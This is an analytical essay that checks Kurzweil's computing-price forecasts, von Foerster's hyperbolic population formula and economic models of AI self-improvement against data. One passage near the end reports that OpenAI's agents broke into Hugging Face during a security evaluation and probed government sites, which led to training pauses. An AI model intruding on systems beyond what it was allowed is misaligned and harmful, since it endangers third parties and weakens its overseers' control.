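To check the formula, one must first decide what counts as a calculation, because computers can work with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and calculations with the rough ones are much cheaper. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits, so that old and new chips are comparable. But Kurzweil said that his figures from 2000 onwards counted the kind of calculation that neural networks need, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations. A fair check would therefore use the short numbers that AI chips work with, usually 8 or 16 bits long.

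Even the growth rate depends on this choice. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought grew tenfold every 5.6 years, doubling every 1.7 years. For calculations with decimal fractions, tenfold growth took 7.7 years and doubling took 2.3. Sandberg and Bostrom also found that the first trend slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to tenfold every 3.5 years, or about one doubling a year. Kurzweil was writing near the end of that fast period, so the rate he reported in 2001 was real.

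His own later data fall short of the formula. In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, he gave the latest point on his chart as a Google computer that performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* identifies it as Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip from 2023. For that year the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶, about 80 times as many. The chip can perform 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so his figure implies a price of about $3,000, at the low end of outside estimates. For 16-bit operations it would imply about $1,500, so he was almost certainly counting 8-bit ones.

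More recent figures come from *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations, counting each 8-bit operation as eight. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000, but the formula requires 1.1 × 10¹⁷.

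| What $1,000 bought | Calculations per second | Shortfall against the 2001 formula | Delay if D is 1 year | Delay if D is 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's best machine, 2023, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 80 times | 6 years | 16 years |
| Epoch AI's best chip, end of 2025, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 250 times | 8 years | 20 years |
| Epoch AI's average, end of 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 630 times | 9 years | 23 years |
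| Epoch AI's average, end of 2025, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,260 times | 10 years | 26 years |

The delay is how long computing would take to reach the level the formula gives for the year in the first column. Inflation accounts for some of the shortfall, since consumer prices in the United States have nearly doubled since 2000. Using 2000 dollars would reduce the shortfall in every row by a little under one doubling. Other adjustments would widen the gap. Epoch AI used the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and left out the cost of the rest of the server. Google's chips also look cheap partly because Epoch AI counted what Google pays to have them made, while most buyers of Nvidia's chips pay a large profit margin.

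Kurzweil nevertheless says that the world has kept to his timetable. He reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. That is a doubling about every 1.3 years, but the 2001 formula predicted a rise of about 220,000 times. The book also describes his chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. A straight line means a constant doubling time, so the upward curve that surprised him in 2001 has gone. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the ends of the line as 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest measurement, which is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.6 years. He also said that the computing power of the cloud doubles every year for the same money.

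His threshold seems to have come down as well. He told the interviewer that matching a person, which he expected in 2029, would take "about a trillion calculations per second". He did not say what such a machine would cost. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, $1,000 would have to buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a twentieth of the level he set in 2001. Computing could reach that level by 2029 if the calculations per second a dollar buys doubled every two years from his latest measurement. A lower threshold can therefore offset slower growth and leave the date unchanged.

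*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a Less Wrong post, defends the accelerating curve. Its author thinks that analysts find doubling times of two to three years because they study periods too short to include more than one of Kurzweil's paradigms, each of which flattens out before another replaces it. The author added a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's old plot, judged it to be on the trend, and calculated a current doubling time of 0.93 years. But the card delivered about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000, roughly 1/130 of what the 2001 formula gives. That gap is easy to overlook because the graph covers more than twenty powers of ten, and the gap takes up only a tenth of its height.

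The argument about short periods is reasonable. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites a study in which the speed of graphics chips doubled every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2017, and eleven years of data on one kind of chip cannot rule out a faster successor. But the post also made a checkable forecast that price-performance would improve about tenfold by 2030 if growth was exponential, and about 1,000-fold if it was accelerating. At a steady pace, the first path means a 2.5-fold improvement in two and three-quarter years, and the second a 15-fold one. Epoch AI's average improved 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025.

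The data cover less than three years, and the growth was uneven. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until the middle of 2024, then roughly a doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Its fitted trend is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 2.3. Someone who believes in the accelerating curve could still interpret the recent growth as the start of a faster trend.

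Starting from Epoch AI's 8-bit average at the end of 2025, the waiting-time formula gives new dates for Kurzweil's two hardware thresholds:

| What $1,000 buys | Kurzweil's date in 2001 | D = 1 year | D = 1.7 years | D = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain (2 × 10¹⁶) | 2023 | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| The human race (2 × 10²⁶) | 2049 | 2066 | 2094 | 2126 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date of the nearer threshold (about seven doublings away) by ten years and the date of the further one (forty doublings away) by sixty. *Halfway to the Singularity* is more pessimistic than any of these columns. It predicts that $1,000 will buy only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2045, though the best chip in Epoch AI's data was already within about one doubling of the lower figure.

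### Why computing power alone does not fix the date

The price of $1,000 is another arbitrary choice, because it sets the date when brain-level hardware becomes cheap, and people with more money can have it long before then. At Epoch AI's average, enough chips to reach Kurzweil's figure for one brain cost about $114,000 at the end of 2025, which a university department could easily afford. A billion dollars buys a million times as much computing as $1,000 does, so a company that spends that much can reach a given level about twenty doublings earlier. In 2001 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and ordinary computers to match it about a decade later.

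Hardware is also not enough without the right software, as Kurzweil accepts. The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he adapts an idea of Vinge's and argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

Better software can also bring the date forward. A program that does the same work with a hundredth of the calculations lowers K by a factor of 100 and saves between six and seven doublings. Our World in Data notes that advances in software often bring large speed-ups without better hardware, and its price series leaves them out. So even if the hardware trend is exactly right, the predicted date could be too early or too late.

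Kurzweil argued that the software would be ready in time. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. He thought the task manageable because the genome, which contains the brain's design, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information without its repetition. According to AI Impacts, he also wrote in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year.

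But these are rates for collecting data about the brain, and doubling the data doesn't necessarily double our understanding. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. Applying the waiting-time formula to software requires a unit of understanding, a threshold in that unit and a doubling time, and he had none of them.

Measuring intelligence raises a similar difficulty. Walsh points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. If every tenfold increase in computing added the same number of points to a machine's test score, computing could grow exponentially while the score rose by a few points a year. Someone who set the threshold as a test score would then have to find out how many calculations each point requires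 before using a trend in chip prices to estimate a date.

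## Growth models that contain their own date

The constants of a hyperbolic growth curve determine the year in which it becomes infinite. The best-known such date is Friday 13 November 2026, about a month from now. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960) that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The population is now a little over eight billion.

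### A formula for world population

The three men and women behind the formula worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be different. Because people communicate, a larger number of them can cooperate better against the hazards of nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They therefore made the growth rate rise with a power of the population, N:

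dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, t₀ is the year in which the formula becomes infinite, and a, k and K are constants.

They gathered 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958, left out any that seemed to repeat another, and chose the constants that brought the curve closest to the data. The best value of k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, which makes population almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left. K came out at 179 billion and t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. (The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, though an error range of eleven years hardly justifies naming a day.)

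When k is this close to 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains. Estimates made from the data centuries ago would have given roughly the same period. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula works badly for the distant past, putting a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as astronomers estimated it in 1960.

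The article also called for halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. It predicted that otherwise the great-great-grandchildren of people alive at the time would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed.

### Why population left the curve

For early October 2026, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the real number. Even if the date is moved to 2032, the latest year in the error range, the formula still gives more than 30 billion people today. The 5.5-year margin measured only how well the data fixed the constants, assuming the equation would keep holding, so it could not include the chance that the equation would fail.

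Accounts differ on when the hyperbolic trend in population ended. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, puts the end at around 1970. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* plots later data against the curve and shows a visible departure only around 2000. Both can be right, because the growth rate stopped rising well before the population fell below the curve. The population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and in 1990 it was still slightly above the predicted 5.0 billion. For 2000 the formula gave 6.9 billion, but the actual population was a little over six billion. For 2020 it gave 27 billion, and the actual population was just under eight billion.

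The equation had worked because more people produced more ideas, and the resulting better technology allowed more people to live. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate over the past million years had been roughly proportional to its size, as such a loop implies. In the twentieth century the second half of the loop failed. Richer parents chose to have fewer children, so extra output went into higher incomes and more machinery instead of more people. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it doesn't produce new ideas as more people would. Societies partly compensated by training a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share cannot rise for ever, and new ideas were also getting harder to find.

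*End of the world in 2026?* suggests instead that the formula lacked a limit on resources. That explanation fits the history less well. A shortage of resources should have slowed growth first where food was scarce, by raising the death rate. But growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell, first in countries that had plenty to eat.

### Later hyperbolic fits

Researchers have gone on fitting hyperbolas to history, and many of their dates fall close to the original one.

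| Fit | Data | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population to 1958 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 years |
| Yakovenko | World population since about 1700 | 2030 |
| Bellina and colleagues | "Biological phase transitions" | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | "Canonical milestones" | 2029 |
| *End of the world in 2026?* | World population, including later data | About 2100 |

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) used population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* and found that hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Before that, growth was at first exponential and then sped up gradually. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, but the population has been diverging from it this century, so he replaces it with a curve that has a rounded peak in 2030. The time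 left in the new formula never falls below 32 years, which keeps the population finite. The new curve is symmetrical, so if the population followed it past the peak, it would fall by almost 30 per cent by 2062. Demographers generally expect the population to keep growing for several more decades, so the curve may describe the slowdown to date better than it predicts what follows.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted a curve to each of two lists of turning points in the history of the universe and life, such as the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. In both lists, the gap between one event and the next is about half the time left before the singularity. If the last two events on a list are 15 years apart, a curve of this kind has to become infinite about 30 years later. The dates are therefore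 less impressive than they look, because the crowding of recent events, already a weakness of Kurzweil's milestones, is enough to put a singularity in the near future no matter when someone draws up the list.

The milestones also don't confirm the population date. Bellina and colleagues point out that the hyperbola in the population data describes the number of people, while the one in the milestone data describes the number of events per year. The two need different mechanisms to explain them.

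The last row of the table comes from adjusting the curve by eye. *End of the world in 2026?* found that a date of 2100 and a k of 1.17 also fit reasonably well when the data after 1960 are included. So a modest change in the shape of the curve moves the date by more than seventy years, far outside the 1960 error range.

Few people who fit these curves expect anything to become infinite. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities are idealisations which "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". By that standard the population formula was arguably a success, since a change of regime did come, although it was a slowdown and came some sixty years early. If both an explosion and the end of one count as success, the forecast is of little use for predicting what will happen.

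### The research feedback equation

AI could repair the broken half of the loop. If machines can do research, a company or a country can turn extra output into more researchers by buying chips, without waiting for children to grow up. Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort. A constant in front only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how strongly effort raises progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A halves its percentage growth rate.

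With human researchers, E depends on how many people a society can train and pay, and growth slows if their number stops rising. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A is the efficiency of AI software. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

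where c is a constant. This is von Foerster's equation with ε in place of 1/k. If g is the growth rate at the start, the solution is

A = A₀ / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

and it becomes infinite when εgt reaches 1, after a time

T = 1/(εg)

The model has a finite date only if ε is above zero, or equivalently if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. If ε is exactly zero, growth is exponential. If ε is below zero, each improvement does too little to offset the growing difficulty of the next, so growth continues at a falling percentage rate.

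The table assumes that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the moment AI takes over all the research, and that the number of chips stays fixed. The last two columns give the time until efficiency has risen a thousandfold and a millionfold.

| ε | Infinite after | 1,000 times after | 1,000,000 times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | 16 months | 17 months |
| 0.05 | 11 years | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
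| 0.01 | 54 years | 3.6 years | 7.0 years |
| 0 | never | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| −0.05 | never | 4.5 years | 11 years |
| −0.39 | never | 19 years | 302 years |

When ε is near zero, tiny differences in it can move the date at which the formula becomes infinite by decades, or remove that date altogether, but they hardly affect when efficiency reaches a given level. Two people who put ε at 0.01 and −0.05 disagree about whether the formula ever becomes infinite, but their dates for a thousandfold improvement differ by less than a year. The model's infinite date is therefore only the latest by which every threshold, however high, must have been crossed. Anyone who wants to know when human affairs could not continue as before still has to choose a threshold, as with an exponential curve.

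The threshold is also hard to state in these units. Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as capable as before. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent.

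In Kendiukhov's 2020 model, the date of the singularity depends heavily on an assumed exponent. He supposed that processor performance would keep doubling every 18 months until AI matched the human brain, whose performance he set, for illustration, at 100 times the starting level. AI would then take over its own design. The first stage takes ten years. The length of the second is 1/(εg), where g is the growth rate of processor performance and ε determines the exponent. His basic equation sets ε to 1, so the second stage lasts just over two years and the singularity arrives around 2032. If ε were 0.01 and the processors were the same, the second stage would take about 216 years. Kendiukhov notes that the wait tends to infinity as growth approaches a plain exponential.

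### Estimates of the exponent and their uncertainty

The value of 0.39 in the table comes from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who argue that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical preprint from October by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), builds on that paper and gives Chan and colleagues' central estimates as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the previous one. Nine doublings then take about 17 months and make the software 512 times as efficient.

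Those 17 months are close to, but not the same as, the time until the formula becomes infinite. Adding up the endless series of doublings gives 19 months. The formula 1/(εg) gives 16.65 months because it uses 4.5 months as the doubling time at the starting growth rate, and growth speeds up at once, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, and they accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

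Their value for λ is high. In Ord's account of the standard equation, duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, ε would be slightly negative and there would be no finite date. But β would probably change too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, when growth is steady, the ratio r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Such data give only the ratio, not the two exponents separately, so a lower λ would go with a lower β. If r stays at 1.386 and λ is 1, ε is 0.28 and the model reaches infinity in 23 months. The ratio determines whether there is a finite date, but calculating that date also requires the difference between λ and β.

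The ratio r is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate with a 90 per cent credible interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which allows for either an explosion or a gradual slowdown. Li and colleagues turned this interval into a probability distribution, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten.

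The average wait, however, is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that this holds even for someone who is certain that the explosion will come, as long as the probability density of ε is continuous and positive at zero, so that values just above zero remain possible. Halving ε doubles the wait, so although values close to zero are improbable, they produce waits long enough to keep adding to the average. With the numbers above, waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to the average, waits of 20 to 40 years add about another six, and every further doubling does the same without end.

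Someone could accept every premise of this model, be certain that ε is positive and that the event will therefore happen, and still have an infinite expected wait. The median wait can still be a year and a half, so an infinite average doesn't mean that the wait will probably be long. The result depends on how much probability one gives to values of ε near zero. Ruling out every value below 0.05 would make the average finite. The average wait for a thousandfold improvement is also finite, because that takes less than four years even when ε is close to zero.

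Li and colleagues also model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random, and more often as capability rises. The randomness affects when the explosion happens, but not whether it does. With ε at 0.39, if each idea improves the software by 1 per cent, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 per cent of cases. That range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months if each idea doubles the software's efficiency, and to 6.9 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten.

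An observer might not learn in time whether progress is accelerating or merely exponential. Li and colleagues imagine someone who sees every idea arrive and must decide between the two with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If each idea raises efficiency by 1 per cent, the decision takes 130 ideas and about 6.6 months, leaving about ten months before the explosion. If each idea doubles efficiency, it takes nine ideas and about 17 months, leaving fewer than two months on average. Real observers have much poorer information, since they see papers and product releases instead of ideas.

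None of these figures is a forecast. Li and colleagues state that their dates are numerical illustrations of theorems, and that nothing they cite establishes that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. The ranges depend on the size of an idea, which has no direct counterpart that anyone could measure.

### Delays in the loop

In the equations so far, every improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, a laboratory first has to train, test and deploy a new model, so Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on the research workforce. With any delay, however short, the equations no longer give a finite date.

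During any interval as long as the delay, the workforce depends only on improvements made before the interval began, so it can produce only a finite amount of progress. The next interval starts from a higher but still finite level, as does every interval after it. Even so, with a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a million times as efficient would be about a trillion times as efficient 6.4 months later. This is double-exponential growth, the kind that Kurzweil claims for computing. Ord notes that in 2003 Kurzweil preferred it to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

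Ord reaches the same conclusion more generally. He calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time. He proves that a finite date requires capability to grow without limit over successive rounds, and generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Chalmers's four-year series of ever faster machines meets the second condition. If every round takes at least an hour, there is no finite date, whatever each round achieves. Bellina and colleagues found the same in their models of history, where the infinity appears only when they replace separate steps with a continuous curve.

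Two of Ord's examples show that whether a growth model has a finite date may have little to do with how fast it grows. In the first loop, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies capability A by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so there is no finite date. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum, so A becomes infinite at a finite date. If A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, the first loop reaches a number with more than 600 digits in about two years. The second takes about a century to become infinite, and after ninety years A has only reached about 226.

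Ord concludes that a process that works in rounds will by default grow faster than exponentially but without a finite date, and that a true finite-time singularity is harder to achieve than the usual equations suggest. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the time each round takes arbitrarily close to zero. This is a serious objection to a mathematical singularity, but it matters much less if "singularity" means a period of change too fast for human affairs to continue as before, because doubly exponential growth would also cause that.

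Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share of the AI workforce to other tasks, such as safety research, only postpones the date. At their central values, diverting half the workforce moves the date from 17 months away to about 44. To remove the date, the diverted share has to rise with capability, reaching about 47 per cent when the software is ten times as capable as today's and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. Growth would then be exponential.

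### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Chan and colleagues' exponents apply when AI does all the research. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, asks whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

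In the model, whether progress accelerates by itself depends on the product of three quantities. The first is r, the return to research. The second is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1 per cent. The third is the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out unless somebody keeps adding inputs. Under full automation, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the outcome depends only on r.

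Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score on many tests. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the real effect at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The feedback was about three-fifths as strong as needed. They call this a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the effect has been getting stronger, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

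The data behind each part are thin. In the studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the yearly growth in software efficiency ranges from 2.5-fold, for the initial training of large models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building one. The leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If total research effort grew threefold a year, r would be 0.8 with the lowest efficiency figure and 2.1 with the highest. That range includes the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity at a finite date and growth that does not. The laboratories also do not publish how much computing they spend on running AI researchers.

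Reports of how much AI a laboratory uses cannot fill the gap. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 working days of AI agents for every human working day. An agent's working day may be worth much more or much less than a person's. OpenAI also noted that its computing power had grown over the same period and that people still steered the work.

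The strength of the feedback can also change after it becomes self-sustaining. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one. Once that process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly the whole cost, and improving the first any further barely reduces the total. Some processes are already close to their limits. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress will probably come in growth spurts, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then weakens.

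They also separate the abilities that improve AI from those that matter to everyone else. AI might become very good at optimising software, where a computer can quickly check each attempt, but improve much more slowly at work whose results are slow or difficult to judge. Software efficiency could then accelerate towards the finite date in its equation while the economy grew much as before.

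## What would make a singularity arrive late

How late a singularity arrives depends on what happens to growth. A pause delays it by the length of the pause. A lower growth rate lengthens the wait in proportion, so halving the rate doubles the wait. A change in the form of growth, such as from exponential to linear, can make the wait hundreds or thousands of times longer.

The table compares them for a capability that grows by 7 per cent a year, and so doubles about every ten years.

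| | Wait for a 1,000-fold rise | Wait for a 1,000,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 99 years | 197 years |
| Two-year pause | 101 years | 199 years |
| Half the growth rate | 197 years | 395 years |
| The same absolute gain every year | about 14,000 years | about 14 million years |

In the last row, capability grows linearly, rising each year by 7 per cent of its starting level. Raising the threshold from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase doubles the wait under exponential growth but makes it a thousand times longer under linear growth. Kurzweil's assurance that errors of orders of magnitude move his dates by only a few years therefore holds only while growth stays exponential.

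### Pauses

Kurzweil thinks interruptions hardly matter. In 2001, he found it remarkable that the chaos of individual projects added up to such smooth trends. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson wrote of Kurzweil's chart that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars had meaningfully changed the trend in computing. The speaker in STVP's recorded talk *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) also saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy".

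Kurzweil makes a related claim about the economy in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He treats the Depression as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the Depression. If computing also snapped back after a pause, the pause would cause no lasting delay.

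Computing has not improved at a steady rate historically. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the cost of standard calculations on 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the computers of 2006. Before the Second World War, performance improved by about 3 per cent a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. At that rate, performance doubles in 23 years. The cost of a calculation halved about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980, and about every 1.1 years after 1980. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

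Computing departed most from its earlier trend during a world war, when progress sped up. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, also saw the pace quicken during the war as electronic computers appeared. Nordhaus also found a slower period in the 1960s and 1970s, which he could not explain.

Nobody can tell from these data whether the Depression interrupted computing. With growth of 3 per cent a year, a standstill from 1929 to 1939 would have left machines only about a quarter below their trend, a gap too small to see on Kurzweil's chart. Nordhaus had reasonably reliable figures for just 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of how well early machines performed differ by as much as a factor of three. At the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2025, one doubling every 1.7 years, a ten-year standstill would leave chips almost sixty times worse than their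 trend.

Hard drives provide a clearer example of an interruption. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, reports that the price of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat through the end of the article's data.

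Other trends ended without disaster. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on Less Wrong, accused Kurzweil of picking technologies that fitted his law, and a commenter offered transport as a counterexample. The speed record for manned aircraft dated from 1976, and the Concorde had gone out of service without a faster successor. Another commenter replied that engineers could probably build a faster airliner but that nobody would buy it.

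Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, said that transport had reached the top of its S-curve because telephones and video meetings now served many of the purposes people used to travel for. This may be true of business trips, though not of freight. On this account, a trend can end because people no longer want to pay for more of it, long before engineers reach a physical limit. Kurzweil restricts his law to information technologies, where he thinks people always want more.

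AI laboratories began to pause some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. The company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

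In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer and broader delay. He wanted the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which might provide "an extra year or two".

A two-week pause delays the singularity by at most two weeks, and perhaps not at all if rival companies keep working. Chip factories also keep running while a laboratory stops training. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, it grows 1.5 times during a one-year pause, so the laboratory could make up some of the lost time. The delay from OpenAI's September pause is harder to estimate because the pause has no fixed end.

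A temporary slowdown also shifts the curve by a fixed amount. If everyone worked at half speed for four years, the singularity would arrive two years later. That delay would more than double the 17-month wait in Chan and colleagues' central case, but would make little difference to a singularity expected in the 2100s.

### Slower growth

The world's stock of AI computing power grows partly because chips get better for their price and partly because companies spend more on them. In figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's price trend accounts for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2.2 for spending. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at the same rate, the stock's doubling time would eventually lengthen from seven months to 1.7 years. A thousandfold increase would then take about 17 years instead of six.

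Spending growth will have to slow at some point. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' spending at 77 per cent more than in the previous year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would exceed the world's annual output of goods and services, roughly $120 trillion, in about nine years.

Electricity sets a similar limit. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed Colossus 2 as the largest site in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The United States uses roughly 500,000 megawatts of electricity on average, so a site of that size could double only about nine times before it needed the entire national supply.

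None of these limits had stopped growth by the autumn of 2026. In the quarter to late July, Nvidia's revenue was 106 per cent higher than a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). But once AI's share of the economy stops rising, spending on AI can grow only as fast as the economy, though AI could speed up the economy too.

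Growth from spending can look like technical progress. Kurzweil predicted that solar power would meet all the world's energy needs within 16 to 20 years because its total output was doubling every two years. In the comments on the Less Wrong review, one reader objected that Kurzweil had switched from measuring power per dollar to measuring total installations. Another reader cited price data in which power per dollar had taken about a decade to double. At that rate, installations could keep doubling every two years only if buyers kept spending much more.

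Software is another possible source of slow growth. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, whereas computing power for a given price doubled every year. He said that three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier, which roughly fits that estimate. If the singularity required programmers to become a thousand times as productive as they were in 2001, it would arrive around 2061 at that rate, however fast chips improved. (Programs that write code may since have raised the rate.)

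Repeated gaps between paradigms also lower the average growth rate, while a single gap only pauses growth. Suppose each method of making chips gives ten years of growth with a doubling time of 1.7 years, and growth then stops for five years while engineers get the next method working. Computing would double about six times every 15 years, or once every 2.5 years on average. Forty doublings, roughly the number still needed at the end of 2025 to reach Kurzweil's human-race threshold, would take 102 years instead of 68.

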